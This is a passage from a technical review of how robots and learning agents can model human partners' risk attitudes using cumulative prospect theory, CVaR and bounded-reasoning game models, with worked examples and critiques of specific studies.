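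The online tower study had 50 participants. They read the points for each tower but not the odds, which they had to infer from ten short videos. All five stable towers in the videos stood, but only one of the five unstable towers did. After watching, 84% of participants chose the stable tower. The CPT model scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3. The Boltzmann model did no better than a forecast of 50% for each tower, which would score about −1.4.

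Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice trials, each built one tower with the robot using the Boltzmann model and one with it using the CPT model, in an order balanced across participants. The Boltzmann model predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so the robot went for the cup that would start it. Since people built the stable tower in 75% of trials, the robot often reached for the cup they wanted and had to replan. With the CPT model, people finished significantly sooner, and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues use as an indicator of safety.

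Participants also rated the CPT robot as more efficient on a seven-point scale. Their preference for working with it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.07). Ratings of enjoyment and of how well the robot understood them and predicted their choices also favoured the CPT robot, but not significantly. One participant complained that the Boltzmann robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

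### What the good fit can and cannot support

The robot study is direct evidence that correctly predicting what a risk-averse partner will do improves teamwork, although it had only ten participants and one recorded trial per robot. It is weaker evidence for CPT, because a robot with the fixed rule "expect the stable tower" would have reached for the same cups, and the study did not test such a robot.

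The fit scores have a related problem because, in the tower and driving studies, Kwon and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and scored the models on the same shares they had fitted them to. The full CPT model has six adjustable parameters, counting θ, against one for the Boltzmann model, and a single percentage cannot determine all six. For example, with γ fixed at 0.61, the model predicts that 75% of people build the stable tower both when α = 0.7 and θ = 0.81 and when α = 0.5 and θ = 0.61. But if the prize for the unstable tower rises from 105 to 200 points, the first pair of values predicts that 88% will build it and the second only 38%. A model could therefore fit past partners' choices perfectly and still not reliably predict what new partners would do at the new prize.

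The p-values for model fit don't settle this either, because the test appears to measure uncertainty in the fitting rather than variation between people. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 samples of each model's parameters, and the 29 degrees of freedom in the online tower study match those samples, not the 50 participants.

Kwon and colleagues ran one test on choices the models had not been fitted to. They gave 17 people two minutes for each of two mazes, with a 95% chance that one set of rewards applied and a 5% chance that another did. They fitted the models to each person's route through one maze and tested them on the other. CPT predicted the second route significantly better on average. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 went after a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, instead of a certain 2. But 15 of the 17 also chose about 0.9 points over a path that was worth more on average, offering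 1.6 points but with a 5% chance of a large loss.

Taken in isolation, both majority choices agree with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero, because those parameters overweight a 5% chance of either a gain or a loss. No model that adds noise to expected reward predicts both choices as the more likely ones. The maze is therefore stronger evidence for CPT than the towers are, though it involved no partner.

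A maze also requires several moves, while the driving and tower studies each involved a single decision. Kwon and colleagues list this limitation, along with the risk of overfitting when data are scarce. They also note that the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. A robot can count how often a tower falls, but it may have more trouble learning how much a driver minds being late to the rental office.

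### How well CPT describes people

The behaviour that inspired prospect theory has replicated well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. With all countries combined, 94% of the questions gave the original result, as did 12 of 13 contrasts (pairs of questions where the theory predicts a particular change in preferences). But most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the tendency to switch from caution to risk-taking when gains become losses.

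Prospect theory could accommodate 91% of the choice patterns in these contrasts, against 44% for expected utility theory, in which people value outcomes subjectively but take probabilities at face value. The comparison somewhat favours prospect theory, because any pattern that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. Individuals were also less consistent than the totals. The most common number of contrasts in which a person's answers fitted prospect theory but violated expected utility was five. The study shows that the 1979 patterns are real, but it does not show that a robot can predict a given person's choices with an exponent of 0.88.

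The best evidence on prediction comes from a much larger range of gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles on 9,831 problems. They trained neural networks that were constrained to a given theory's structure but learned its curves from the data. They then compared the best-fitting version of each theory on problems held back from training.

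The network limited to expected utility picked the majority's choice in 81.4% of problems, and the one limited to the 1979 form of prospect theory in 82.3%. A network free to use all the information about both gambles reached 84.8%. Cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better than the 1979 form when the researchers used only as much data as earlier studies had, but slightly worse when they used the full dataset. The learned weighting function exaggerated small probabilities much less than classic applications of prospect theory do. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their broader range of problems.

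The free network did better mainly because people value a gamble differently depending on what else is on offer. CPT values each option separately once the reference point is fixed. A builder who treats the sure 20 points as the reference point is already comparing the towers, so the reference point may be a proxy for a more general effect of context. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reached a similar result on a version of this dataset, using a newer method that searches for compact formulas. The search rediscovered prospect theory, with an accuracy of 82.4%, but its best formula combined CPT-like curves with an asymmetric comparison of the two options.

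Differences of two or three percentage points may not matter much to a robot. These models all predict what most people will choose, but a robot works with one person at a time. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) tests CPT person by person. Seror first measures how far a few simple rules, such as "pick the option whose most likely payoff is higher", account for someone's choices. He then fits CPT to that person, simulates choices from the fitted model and checks whether the real choices follow a few rules more closely than the simulated ones. If they do, CPT has missed some structure in the person's behaviour.

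In a dataset of 686 people who each made at least 400 choices, 61.5% failed the CPT model in this sense. The figure fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for the particular problems each person had seen. In another experiment, with 139 people and 70 choices each, CPT was rejected for 14% of people, but a model that used the best of six reference points for each person was rejected for only 1.4%. The second experiment used richer gambles, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, the improvement from personal reference points agrees with the tower calculation. The simple rules offer another explanation of the tower choice. The most likely payoff is 20 points for the stable tower and nothing for the other, so a builder who considers only the most likely payoff will choose the stable tower without weighting any probabilities.

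Parameters fitted to an individual partner are also useful to a robot only if they stay stable from one day to the next. The evidence on this is limited and old. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in sessions several days apart, and the students' cash equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. Parameters fitted to many answers could be more stable than these single answers. But they also found no general trait of risk aversion. Students who were cautious with likely gains tended, if anything, to take more risks with likely losses. If a partner turns down a gamble for a bonus, the robot therefore has little basis for predicting that the same partner will play safe when something is about to break.

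Peterson and colleagues had modest success predicting individuals' choices by fitting parameters to everyone and then adjusting them to each person. On new choices, their best interpretable model had an average squared error of 0.058 per person, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. An agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk during play has to make the same adjustment from far fewer choices.

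### Odds that people read and odds that people learn

CPT's standard parameters describe people who were shown the probabilities, but teammates seldom are. They learn how often a tower falls by building towers, and people who learn odds this way often choose differently from people who read them. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who read the odds usually choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who rely on their own samples usually choose as though rare outcomes were less likely.

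Part of the gap arises because people have seen too few cases, not because they distort probabilities. A builder who tries the unstable tower five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it stand (0.8 to the fifth power), and would have good reason to avoid it. Someone who has driven through ten lights, each with a 5% chance of turning red, has a 60% chance of having met no red light.

This complicates the interpretation of Kwon and colleagues' tower results, because none of their participants read that the unstable tower had a 20% chance of standing. The online group saw one success in five videos, and the laboratory group had ten practice trials. If experience lowers the weight of a 20% chance from 0.26 to below 0.23, the stable tower has the higher value even with an exponent of 0.88 and a reference point of zero. A model fitted to these participants may fail for a newcomer who reads the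 odds, and a partner's preferences may shift during a session as they rely more on practice and less on instructions.

The large datasets do not cleanly separate choices based on described odds from choices based on experience. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that, in the data behind Peterson and colleagues' work, each participant faced 16 problems with feedback about the results and four without. Participants could normally read the odds in both conditions, so feedback supplemented the description. Seror's largest dataset also consists of choices with feedback. A robot's partner who must rely on experience alone does not exactly match either condition.

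### How firm is loss aversion?

Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory and the most open to dispute. In the 1992 experiment, students offered a coin toss that could lose them $50 typically wanted a possible win of about $101. Ruggeri and colleagues caution that their replication cannot distinguish loss aversion from rival explanations for such choices, such as a preference for leaving things as they are. The two explanations could call for different robot designs, because a partner who dislikes losses will reject a risky plan whoever proposes it, while one who prefers the status quo may go along with the same plan if the robot has already started on it.

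Loss aversion may also depend on the problem. Peterson and colleagues' best interpretable model switches between two value curves depending on the gambles on offer, one of which clearly shows loss aversion. The largest and smallest payoffs and their spread best predicted which curve the model used. If that carries over to joint tasks, a designer who measures λ in one task cannot assume it will be the same in the next.

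Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic risk sensitivity and loss aversion in cumulative prospect theory*, also identify technical restrictions on using CPT's value functions to represent loss aversion at the reference point. The power function shows how such a problem can arise. The ratio of the pain of losing x to the pleasure of winning x is $\lambda x^{\beta-\alpha}$, which equals λ for every x only if the exponents for gains (α) and losses (β) are the same. With λ = 2.25, α = 0.88 and β = 0.80, a loss of 1 point counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, but a loss of 1,000 points counts only 1.3 times as much. Multiplying every score in a game by 1,000 would therefore make the simulated partner much less loss-averse, even though the game is otherwise unchanged.

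For reasons like these, some researchers now use the theory more cautiously. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which studies how language models choose between gambles, cites the continuing debate over prospect theory in humans and treats its fitted parameters as "a compact behavioral summary rather than a definitive mechanism". This reading also suits a robot's model of its partner. The fitted parameters can summarise how people chose between these two towers, with these payoffs and this much practice. A designer who changes the towers, the payoffs or the amount of practice needs to check the parameters against new choices.

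## Risk-sensitive objectives over many steps

Unlike the tower builder, who makes one choice and receives one payoff, a cook in Overcooked makes hundreds of moves, each of which affects the options that follow. Designers usually give a simulated cook a risk attitude by changing its training objective from the average return to one that also depends on the spread or the tail of the returns. A policy trained this way could serve as a model of a cautious partner or as a cautious AI teammate. Researchers have mostly studied these objectives in simulations with no human partner.

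### Three objectives and the two towers

Let G be the return. The exponential or entropic objective is

$$U_\eta(G)=-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta G}\right]$$

The coefficient η (eta) sets the degree of risk aversion. *Deep Hedging* (2022), which applies the objective to financial trading, states that it approaches the average return as η goes to zero and the worst possible return as η grows without bound. For small η, the objective is roughly the average return minus η/2 times the variance.

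Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction q of returns. At q = 0.1, it is the average over the worst tenth of games. At q = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as q approaches zero it approaches the minimum. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, argue that CVaR suits models of human and animal planning because rare disasters, such as road accidents or predator attacks, strongly affect both survival and worry.

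The third objective applies cumulative prospect theory to the whole return:

$$C(G)=\int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(u^+(G)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(u^-(G)>z)\big)\,dz$$

Here u⁺ is the subjective value of a gain, u⁻ is the subjective size of a loss, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the probability weighting functions. If none of these functions distorts the gains, losses or probabilities, C(G) is the average return.

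The stable tower is worth 20 points under the first two objectives at any setting, because its payoff is certain. The unstable tower, with its 20% chance of 105 points, loses value as risk aversion grows:

| Objective | Setting | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | none | 21.0 |
| Entropic | η = 0.001 | 20.1 |
| Entropic | η = 0.01 | 13.9 |
| CVaR | q = 0.99 | 20.2 |
| CVaR | q = 0.9 | 11.7 |
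| CVaR | q = 0.8 or less | 0 |

For q = 0.9, the worst 90% of cases consist of the 80% in which the tower falls and another 10% in which it stands, so the average is 0.1 × 105 / 0.9 = 11.7. The stable tower becomes preferable once q drops below 84/85, or about 0.988, or, under the entropic objective, once η exceeds about 0.00116 (the variance approximation gives 0.00113). Both thresholds are very close to risk neutrality, so even slight risk aversion under either objective produces the choice that most builders made. That choice is therefore weak evidence of how cautious a builder is.

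If every payoff is ten times larger, the entropic threshold falls to a tenth of its former value, while the CVaR threshold stays at 0.988. *Deep Hedging* regards the entropic behaviour as more natural, since people may well worry more than ten times as much about a position ten times as large. But a designer who fits η to one scoring system has to adjust it before using it with another. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) calls exponential utility the most common risk measure in its field but cautions that it may not reflect a given user's preferences.

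### One tower or a hundred

Suppose a builder makes 100 towers in a session, and each unstable tower stands or falls independently of the others. If the builder applies CVaR with q = 0.9 to each tower separately, a stable tower always scores higher than an unstable one, at 20 points to 11.7. If the builder applies it to the session total, 100 unstable towers score higher than 100 stable ones, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over a session. The unstable towers earn 2,100 points on average, and even the worst 90% of sessions average about 2,016, compared with 2,000 for the stable towers. A designer therefore has to decide whether the person is cautious about each tower or about the session total, as well as how cautious the person is.

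The entropic objective gives the same answer for this session either way. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the values of independent towers simply add up. At η = 0.002, an unstable tower is worth 19.3 points whether it is the only one or one of a hundred. The same property preserves a version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\eta\,[r(s,a,s')+V(s')]}$$

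A planner can use this equation to work backwards from the end of the game, as it can with average reward. According to *Deep Hedging*, no other utility function except the plain average has this consistency over time.

*Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) shows that the whole-return and step-by-step definitions agree when the starting state is fixed and the policy is deterministic, but models of people usually include random choices. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose between a sure 0 points and a sure 40. In that paper's step-by-step definition, the planner takes a plain average over the person's choices, which gives 20 points. The whole-return definition treats the coin toss like any other risk and gives 18.0 at η = 0.01. Discounting later rewards adds another complication. *Beyond Average Return in Markov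 Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the planner must then use a different coefficient at each step, so the best action in a given state depends on the time.

CVaR and CPT applied to the whole return do not obey the usual recursion, because the best action can depend on the reward collected so far as well as the current state. Suppose a cook regards 200 points as the target for a game and has time for one more soup, worth 20 points. At 180 points, the cook sees the soup as avoiding a loss, but at 260, as a further gain. The cook may therefore be willing to take different risks in the two games, even if the kitchen looks identical.

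The planner can deal with this by adding the running total to the state. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the state, the time and the running total are enough for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total, provided that the state and action determine each reward. A planner can also use distributional dynamic programming, which carries forward whole distributions of returns instead of their averages. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that this method can optimise any expected utility when the game has a fixed length and no discounting. That result does not cover CPT, which is not an expected utility because it weights probabilities.

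Probability weighting also means that the best policy may be random. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero, always building the unstable tower has a CPT value of 15.66. Building it 90% of the time and the stable tower otherwise has a value of 15.72. The mixture lowers the chance of 105 points from 20% to 18%, which reduces its decision weight by only 0.013, and adds a 10% chance of 20 points with a weight of 0.060. The gain is tiny, but no deterministic policy can match it. The calculation also assumes that the builder evaluates the random choice of tower and the tower's outcome as a single gamble, which the designer would need to test.

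### Changing one's mind halfway

Someone who judges risk afresh at every step can be time-inconsistent, meaning they make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with a person who cares only about the worst 10% of outcomes. The person's first move has a 90% chance of earning 2 points and a 10% chance of leading to a second decision. The second decision is between a safe option that always gives 0 points and a risky option that has a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2.

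Before the first move, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the person reaches the second decision. The risky option averages 0.7 points across those outcomes, so the person plans to take it. But at the second decision, the person again looks at the worst 10% of what could happen next. The risky option loses 2 points in all of those cases, so the person switches to the safe option.

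Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of using CVaR over several steps:

- Fixed CVaR applies the same tail fraction to the remaining return at every decision. It produces the reversal above.
- Precommitted CVaR judges every plan by the tail of the return from the starting point. To keep to the plan, it adjusts the tail fraction as luck unfolds, here from 0.1 at the start to 1 at the second decision.
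- Nested CVaR works backwards from the end and applies the same tail fraction at each step to the CVaR values already calculated for the next one.

Without discounting, and with rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, the precommitted and nested values are

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{q}[R_0+R_1+R_2+\cdots]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[R_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_q[R_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_q[R_2+\cdots]]\big]$$

Precommitted and nested CVaR both produce consistent plans, but the plans can be very different. In an extended version of the two-decision problem, the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5 points through a run of bad luck. With a tail fraction of 0.1, nested CVaR treats the bad luck at each step as certain, so the person accepts a sure loss of 4 points at the start to avoid the possible loss of 5.

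Much milder risks can compound in this way too. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan consider a journey with a 5% chance of failure at each step and a single reward at the end. With a tail fraction of 0.1, nested CVaR treats the 5% chance as 50%. A reward of 1 that is three steps away is then worth 0.125, although the traveller would collect it 86% of the time.

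In another simulation, an agent starts at the top left of a grid above a pit of lava. It earns 3 points for leaving on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left, and loses 15 for falling into the lava. Each move may knock the agent down a row, and moving right is riskier. With a tail fraction of 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal and keeps going even beside the lava. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back after being knocked down, and the nested agent quits immediately.

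These differences would matter to a teammate. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying something along a risky route and the person stumbles. If the robot expects precommitted behaviour but the person follows a fixed-CVaR objective, the robot will keep going while the person turns back, and they will pull in opposite directions. Measuring the person's caution before the journey would not prevent this, because a precommitted person and a fixed-CVaR person can start from the same point with the same tail fraction.

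Precommitted CVaR is sometimes more cautious than nested CVaR. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a person earns money with each pump of a virtual balloon but loses the earnings if it bursts, so they face another choice only after a lucky pump. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, calculate that the precommitted version stops earlier than the nested one because it becomes more cautious after good luck. They had not yet tested these mathematical predictions with people.

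Gagne and Dayan have some human evidence that CVaR is useful. They refitted the choices of 792 people in an existing experiment, the two-step task. In each of 200 trials, a person picked one of two symbols, which led to one of two further pairs of options, and the second choice was either rewarded or not. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the CVaR model fitted slightly better on average than one based on expected reward, but it was the better model for only 40% of the participants, some of whom appeared strongly risk-averse. The three versions of CVaR fitted the data equally well, so a designer cannot use the experiment to choose between them. The experiment also did not test teamwork, because everyone played alone.

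### Learning to maximise a CPT value

An agent that learns by trial and error does not know the distribution of its returns, so it has to estimate the CPT value from sample games. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the first method for this. It runs the same policy many times, sorts the returns from worst to best, and weights each according to its rank. If there are 100 returns, all gains, an ordinary average gives the best one a weight of 1%, while Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function gives it about 5.5%.

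Because the estimate depends so heavily on a few extreme games, it needs a lot of data. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes about four times as many games. For weighting functions like those fitted to people, Prashanth and colleagues' bound implies nearly ten times as many with an exponent of 0.61.

To improve the policy, Prashanth and colleagues change all its parameters slightly in a random direction, estimate the CPT value, do the same in the opposite direction, and move towards the better result. They tested this on simulated traffic lights, using the delay under fixed-time signals as the reference point. The CPT-trained controller achieved a higher CPT value than controllers trained on average delay or on CPT's value function without its probability weighting. This confirms that the method optimises CPT value, but no real drivers rated the controllers, so we don't know whether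 they would prefer this one.

Random changes become inefficient when a policy has many parameters. Lepel and Barakat derive a direct formula for the gradient, the direction in which the CPT value rises fastest:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(G)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

Here h_t is the history of the game up to step t. The standard formula uses G instead of φ(G), so actions in high-scoring games become more likely. The function φ converts each return into its effect on the CPT value, using the value function and the slope of the weighting function. This can change the relative influence of games in the same batch, which is how the agent comes to prefer a different policy.

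Lepel and Barakat show the effect with two simple choices. In the first, the agent can take a sure 2 points or a coin toss between 5 and 0. In the second, the same amounts are losses. An agent trained on average reward gambles on the gains and takes the sure loss, while an entropic agent takes the sure option both times. The CPT agent takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss, as people often do. In separate grid-world tests, the new method scaled better to larger grids than the random-perturbation method.

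The method is only guaranteed to approach policies where the gradient is zero, and these may not be the best policies. The proof also excludes Tversky and Kahneman's original weighting function, because its slope becomes infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. A designer has to smooth the function near 0 and 1 before using it, which changes how the model treats the rarest events.

Another approach applies CPT at every step, which makes the value recursive again. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, do this by taking the CPT value of the immediate cost plus the discounted value of what follows. In a simulated grid with four obstacles, their best CPT agent hit the lowest-cost obstacle an average of 0.01 times per run, compared with 29.82 times for an agent trained by standard Q-learning to minimise expected cost.

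Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a human user, but they recorded no human routes for comparison. The baseline also looks poorly trained. The cost of hitting that obstacle was ten times that of an ordinary step, so an agent that minimised expected cost would have little reason to hit it 30 times. The CPT agents even had lower total costs in most runs, so their advantage may come partly from better learning rather than from a more human attitude to risk.

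Lepel and Barakat describe a 2024 method by Ethayarajh and colleagues that fine-tunes language models on human feedback using CPT without probability distortion. Leaving out the distortion makes the problem much easier, because the objective is again the average of a transformed score. The value function shapes how the model learns from feedback and does not predict which risks a partner will take, so good fine-tuning results would not be evidence that CPT describes a teammate's choices.

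### CPT-MADDPG

*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* (Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends CPT to several agents that learn together. Its algorithm, CPT-MADDPG, builds on a standard method, Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. Each agent has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the agent's actions based on what that agent can observe. The critic, used only in training, estimates the return from all the agents' actions together. The actor learns by shifting towards actions with higher estimated returns.

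In the main algorithm as printed, the critic learns from the ordinary reward, and CPT enters only through the actor's gradient:

$$\nabla J_i\approx\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\nu\Phi_i}\,\nabla\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

Here μ_i is agent i's actor, o_i is its observation, and Q_i is its critic. The number Φ_i is the CPT value of the finished games in the current training batch, and ν controls its influence.

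Φ_i is a single number for the whole batch, so the factor $e^{\nu\Phi_i}$ multiplies every example equally and can move outside the average, leaving the ordinary gradient. The factor is always positive, so for any given batch the update points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and is zero in the same places. In plain gradient ascent, only the step size would change. Lalmohammed and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a steady factor.

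The factor varies from batch to batch, so batches with better games have slightly more influence. That may change how fast the agents learn, or which policy an imperfect training run produces, but it gives the agents no systematic reason to avoid risk. In the tower task, a critic trained on points would rate the unstable tower at 21 and the stable one at 20, and the actor would shift towards choosing the unstable tower whatever the CPT value of the batch.

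The printed description is inconsistent, however. According to the abstract, CPT enters both the actor and the critic, but only two extensions of the algorithm pass rewards through a CPT-style value function before the critic learns from them. This step could change the policy that the agents seek. The results might therefore reflect real differences in risk attitude if the main experiments used such a critic, but differences in learning speed or chance are more likely explanations if they used the main algorithm as printed.

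The cooperative test was Simple Spread, in which agents try to cover several landmarks without colliding. With "moderate" CPT settings, they learned faster at first and ended with about the same coverage as the baseline. With "extreme" settings, they hesitated near the landmarks and covered far less. When agents could see one another's CPT values, they still coordinated even if their risk settings differed. Letting the settings change during training made the rewards swing widely, and the agents never settled on a stable policy.

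In the pursuit game, Simple Tag, a predator earns 10 points each time it catches its prey. The moderate setting produced occasional spikes in reward, while the extreme setting gave steadier but lower rewards and slower learning. Lalmohammed and colleagues interpret these results as risk-seeking and loss aversion, but their labels are inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman's value-function parameters count as "extreme" in Simple Tag but "moderate" in the cooperative game, Simple Spread. They also attribute the faster learning in Simple Spread to risk-seeking, but their table of settings lists that version as risk-averse.

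The auction result is the hardest to attribute to CPT. Each agent learned what an item was worth to it, between 0 and 100, and the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. The CPT agents mostly bid close to the maximum. They earned more than the risk-neutral agents at first, but their average reward later fell below zero. Lalmohammed and colleagues say this matches the overbidding described in earlier research on CPT bidders.

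Yet an average loss means that the agents sometimes won by bidding more than the item was worth to them. If they had bid its exact value instead, they would have lost nothing, whatever the others bid. Under CPT with an increasing value function, a bidder never prefers the larger loss, however loss-averse they are. The late results therefore look more like a failure to learn than a human attitude to risk.

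In all of these experiments, the agents played only with other trained agents, and Lalmohammed and colleagues did not compare the agents' movements with human recordings. The cooperative results show how changes to the training procedure affected a simulated team, but they are not evidence that a person would find such an agent easier to predict or work with.

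## Limited reasoning about the partner, combined with risk

When two people share a task, the main uncertainty is often what the partner will do. A cook who leaves onions on a counter for the other cook to collect takes the risk that the other cook won't collect them. To predict that choice, a model of the person has to represent both what they expect of their partner and how much risk they accept.

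### How sure a hunter has to be

In a stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or catch hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4 points. A hunter who catches hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p points on average, so an expected-value player hunts stag when p is above 75%. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) gives the general threshold as

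$$p^*=\frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

where a is the payoff for coordinating, b the payoff for trying alone and c the safe payoff.

A CPT player with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero hunts stag only if

$$w^+(p)\times 4^{0.88}>3^{0.88}$$

This requires a decision weight above 0.776, which this player assigns only when the chance of success, p, exceeds about 94%. The value curve alone would raise the threshold only from 75% to 78%. Probability weighting causes the rest of the increase, because the player treats a 94% chance of success as if it were 78%.

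The threshold also depends on what the hunter regards as normal:

| Reference point | How the hunter sees the hare | Certainty needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | a gain of 3 | 94% |
| 3 points | neither gain nor loss | 94% |
| 4 points | a loss of 1 | 75% |

A hunter who is used to sharing stags may take 4 points as the reference point. The hare then counts as a loss, and people with these parameters will gamble to avoid a certain loss. CPT therefore does not always make a partner more cautious than an expected-value player. This is true even with a reference point of zero. If the hare were worth half a point, the CPT player would hunt stag at about 7% certainty, while the expected-value player would need 12.5%.

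### Levels of reasoning and noisy replies

These thresholds do not determine how sure the hunter actually is. The classical answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. When both players maximise expected value, the stag hunt has three equilibria: both hunters always hunt stag, both always catch hare, or each hunts stag 75% of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. A Nash equilibrium assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's policies and respond perfectly, and it gives no reason to expect one of the three over the others.

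In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on, so players' expectations of each other need not be correct. If level-0 hunters toss a coin, level-1 hunters expect their partner to hunt stag only 50% of the time and choose hare, and so do players at every higher level. If level-0 hunters choose stag 80% of the time, expected-value players at every higher level hunt stag. The designer's choice of level-0 rule can therefore determine the prediction.

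In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one immediately below. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, give the usual formula for the share of partners whom a level-k player believes to be at level h:

$$g_k(h)=\frac{\tau^h/h!}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\tau^l/l!}$$

The parameter τ (tau) sets how much weight goes to the deeper levels. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of partners to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. If level 0 hunts stag 80% of the time and level 1 always does, this player is 92% sure that the partner will hunt stag. Under level-k reasoning, the same player would be 100% sure. A CPT hunter who needs to be 94% sure before hunting stag could therefore act differently under the two models.

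A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps correct expectations but allows slips. Each player chooses by the Boltzmann formula, given the other's actual probability of each action. For two identical expected-value hunters, the equilibrium probability of hunting stag satisfies

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(4p-3)}}$$

With a rationality coefficient θ of 5, one solution has each hunter choosing stag 99% of the time. If θ is below about 3.6, the only solution has both hunters choosing stag at most half the time. Each hunter's mistakes make stag riskier for the other, who then chooses it less often.

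In quantal level-k reasoning, each level replies noisily to the one below, so players have wrong expectations about their partner and also make mistakes in their own choices. Suppose level-0 hunters always choose stag and θ is 3. Expected-value players at levels 1 to 7 then hunt stag 95%, 92%, 88%, 83%, 73%, 44% and 2% of the time. A small doubt about the partner grows with each level until players almost never cooperate, so deeper reasoning hurts the team in this example.

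Probability weighting makes the collapse much faster. With θ at 5 and a reference point of zero, a CPT hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag chooses stag 98% of the time. A hunter at the next level, who accounts for the 2% chance that the partner won't choose stag, chooses it only 81% of the time, and a hunter at the level after that only 7%. At this θ, two CPT hunters have no QRE in which they mostly hunt stag. If they kept the same value curve but used the true probabilities, they would have a QRE in which they hunt stag about 95% of the time.

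### Bounded risk-sensitive Markov games

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) extends this combination to tasks with many steps. It uses quantal level-k reasoning partly because Wright and Leyton-Brown had found that models of this type predicted people's choices in simultaneous-move games better than QRE did.

Their algorithm starts from a level-0 policy and works upwards. To find the level-k policy, it takes the partner's level k−1 policy as fixed and computes the value of each state s by repeating this update until the values settle:

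$$V_k(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{a^p}\rho(a^p)\,u\big(R(s,a,a^p)+\gamma V_k(s')\big)$$

This is the Bellman equation with a CPT value in place of the average. Here aᵖ is the partner's action, u is CPT's value curve, and ρ(aᵖ) is the decision weight of the partner's action, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The algorithm then converts the values of the player's actions into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula and moves up to the next level. Every action has a predictable effect on the world, so the partner's choice is the only source of risk.

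Tian and colleagues prove that the values settle if every reward is at least 1. The condition is needed because the power curve becomes extremely steep near zero, where small errors could grow with each repetition. It also means that a designer must represent a collision as a smaller positive reward, which removes loss aversion altogether when the reference point is zero.

They also infer the players' rewards, probability weighting and reasoning levels from recorded behaviour. They update the probability of each reasoning level using Bayes' rule. In the quantal level-k example above, suppose a hunter is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 6. A level-1 hunter catches hare 5% of the time and a level-6 hunter 56% of the time, so seeing the hunter catch one hare raises the probability of level 6 from 50% to 92%.

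In simulations, two players had to leave a room through specified doors without colliding. The inference method recovered the players' rewards more accurately than a risk-neutral method did, and also estimated their levels and risk parameters. The method assumes that the recorded players follow quantal level-k policies with CPT values. The simulations test whether it can recover the settings of such players, but people may not reason this way.

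### When a bias helps the team

Biases about risk can also make cooperation easier. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021) combines CPT with level-k reasoning in a theoretical model of self-interested players. In this model, a bias towards optimism and the capacity to plan ahead both significantly increase cooperation.

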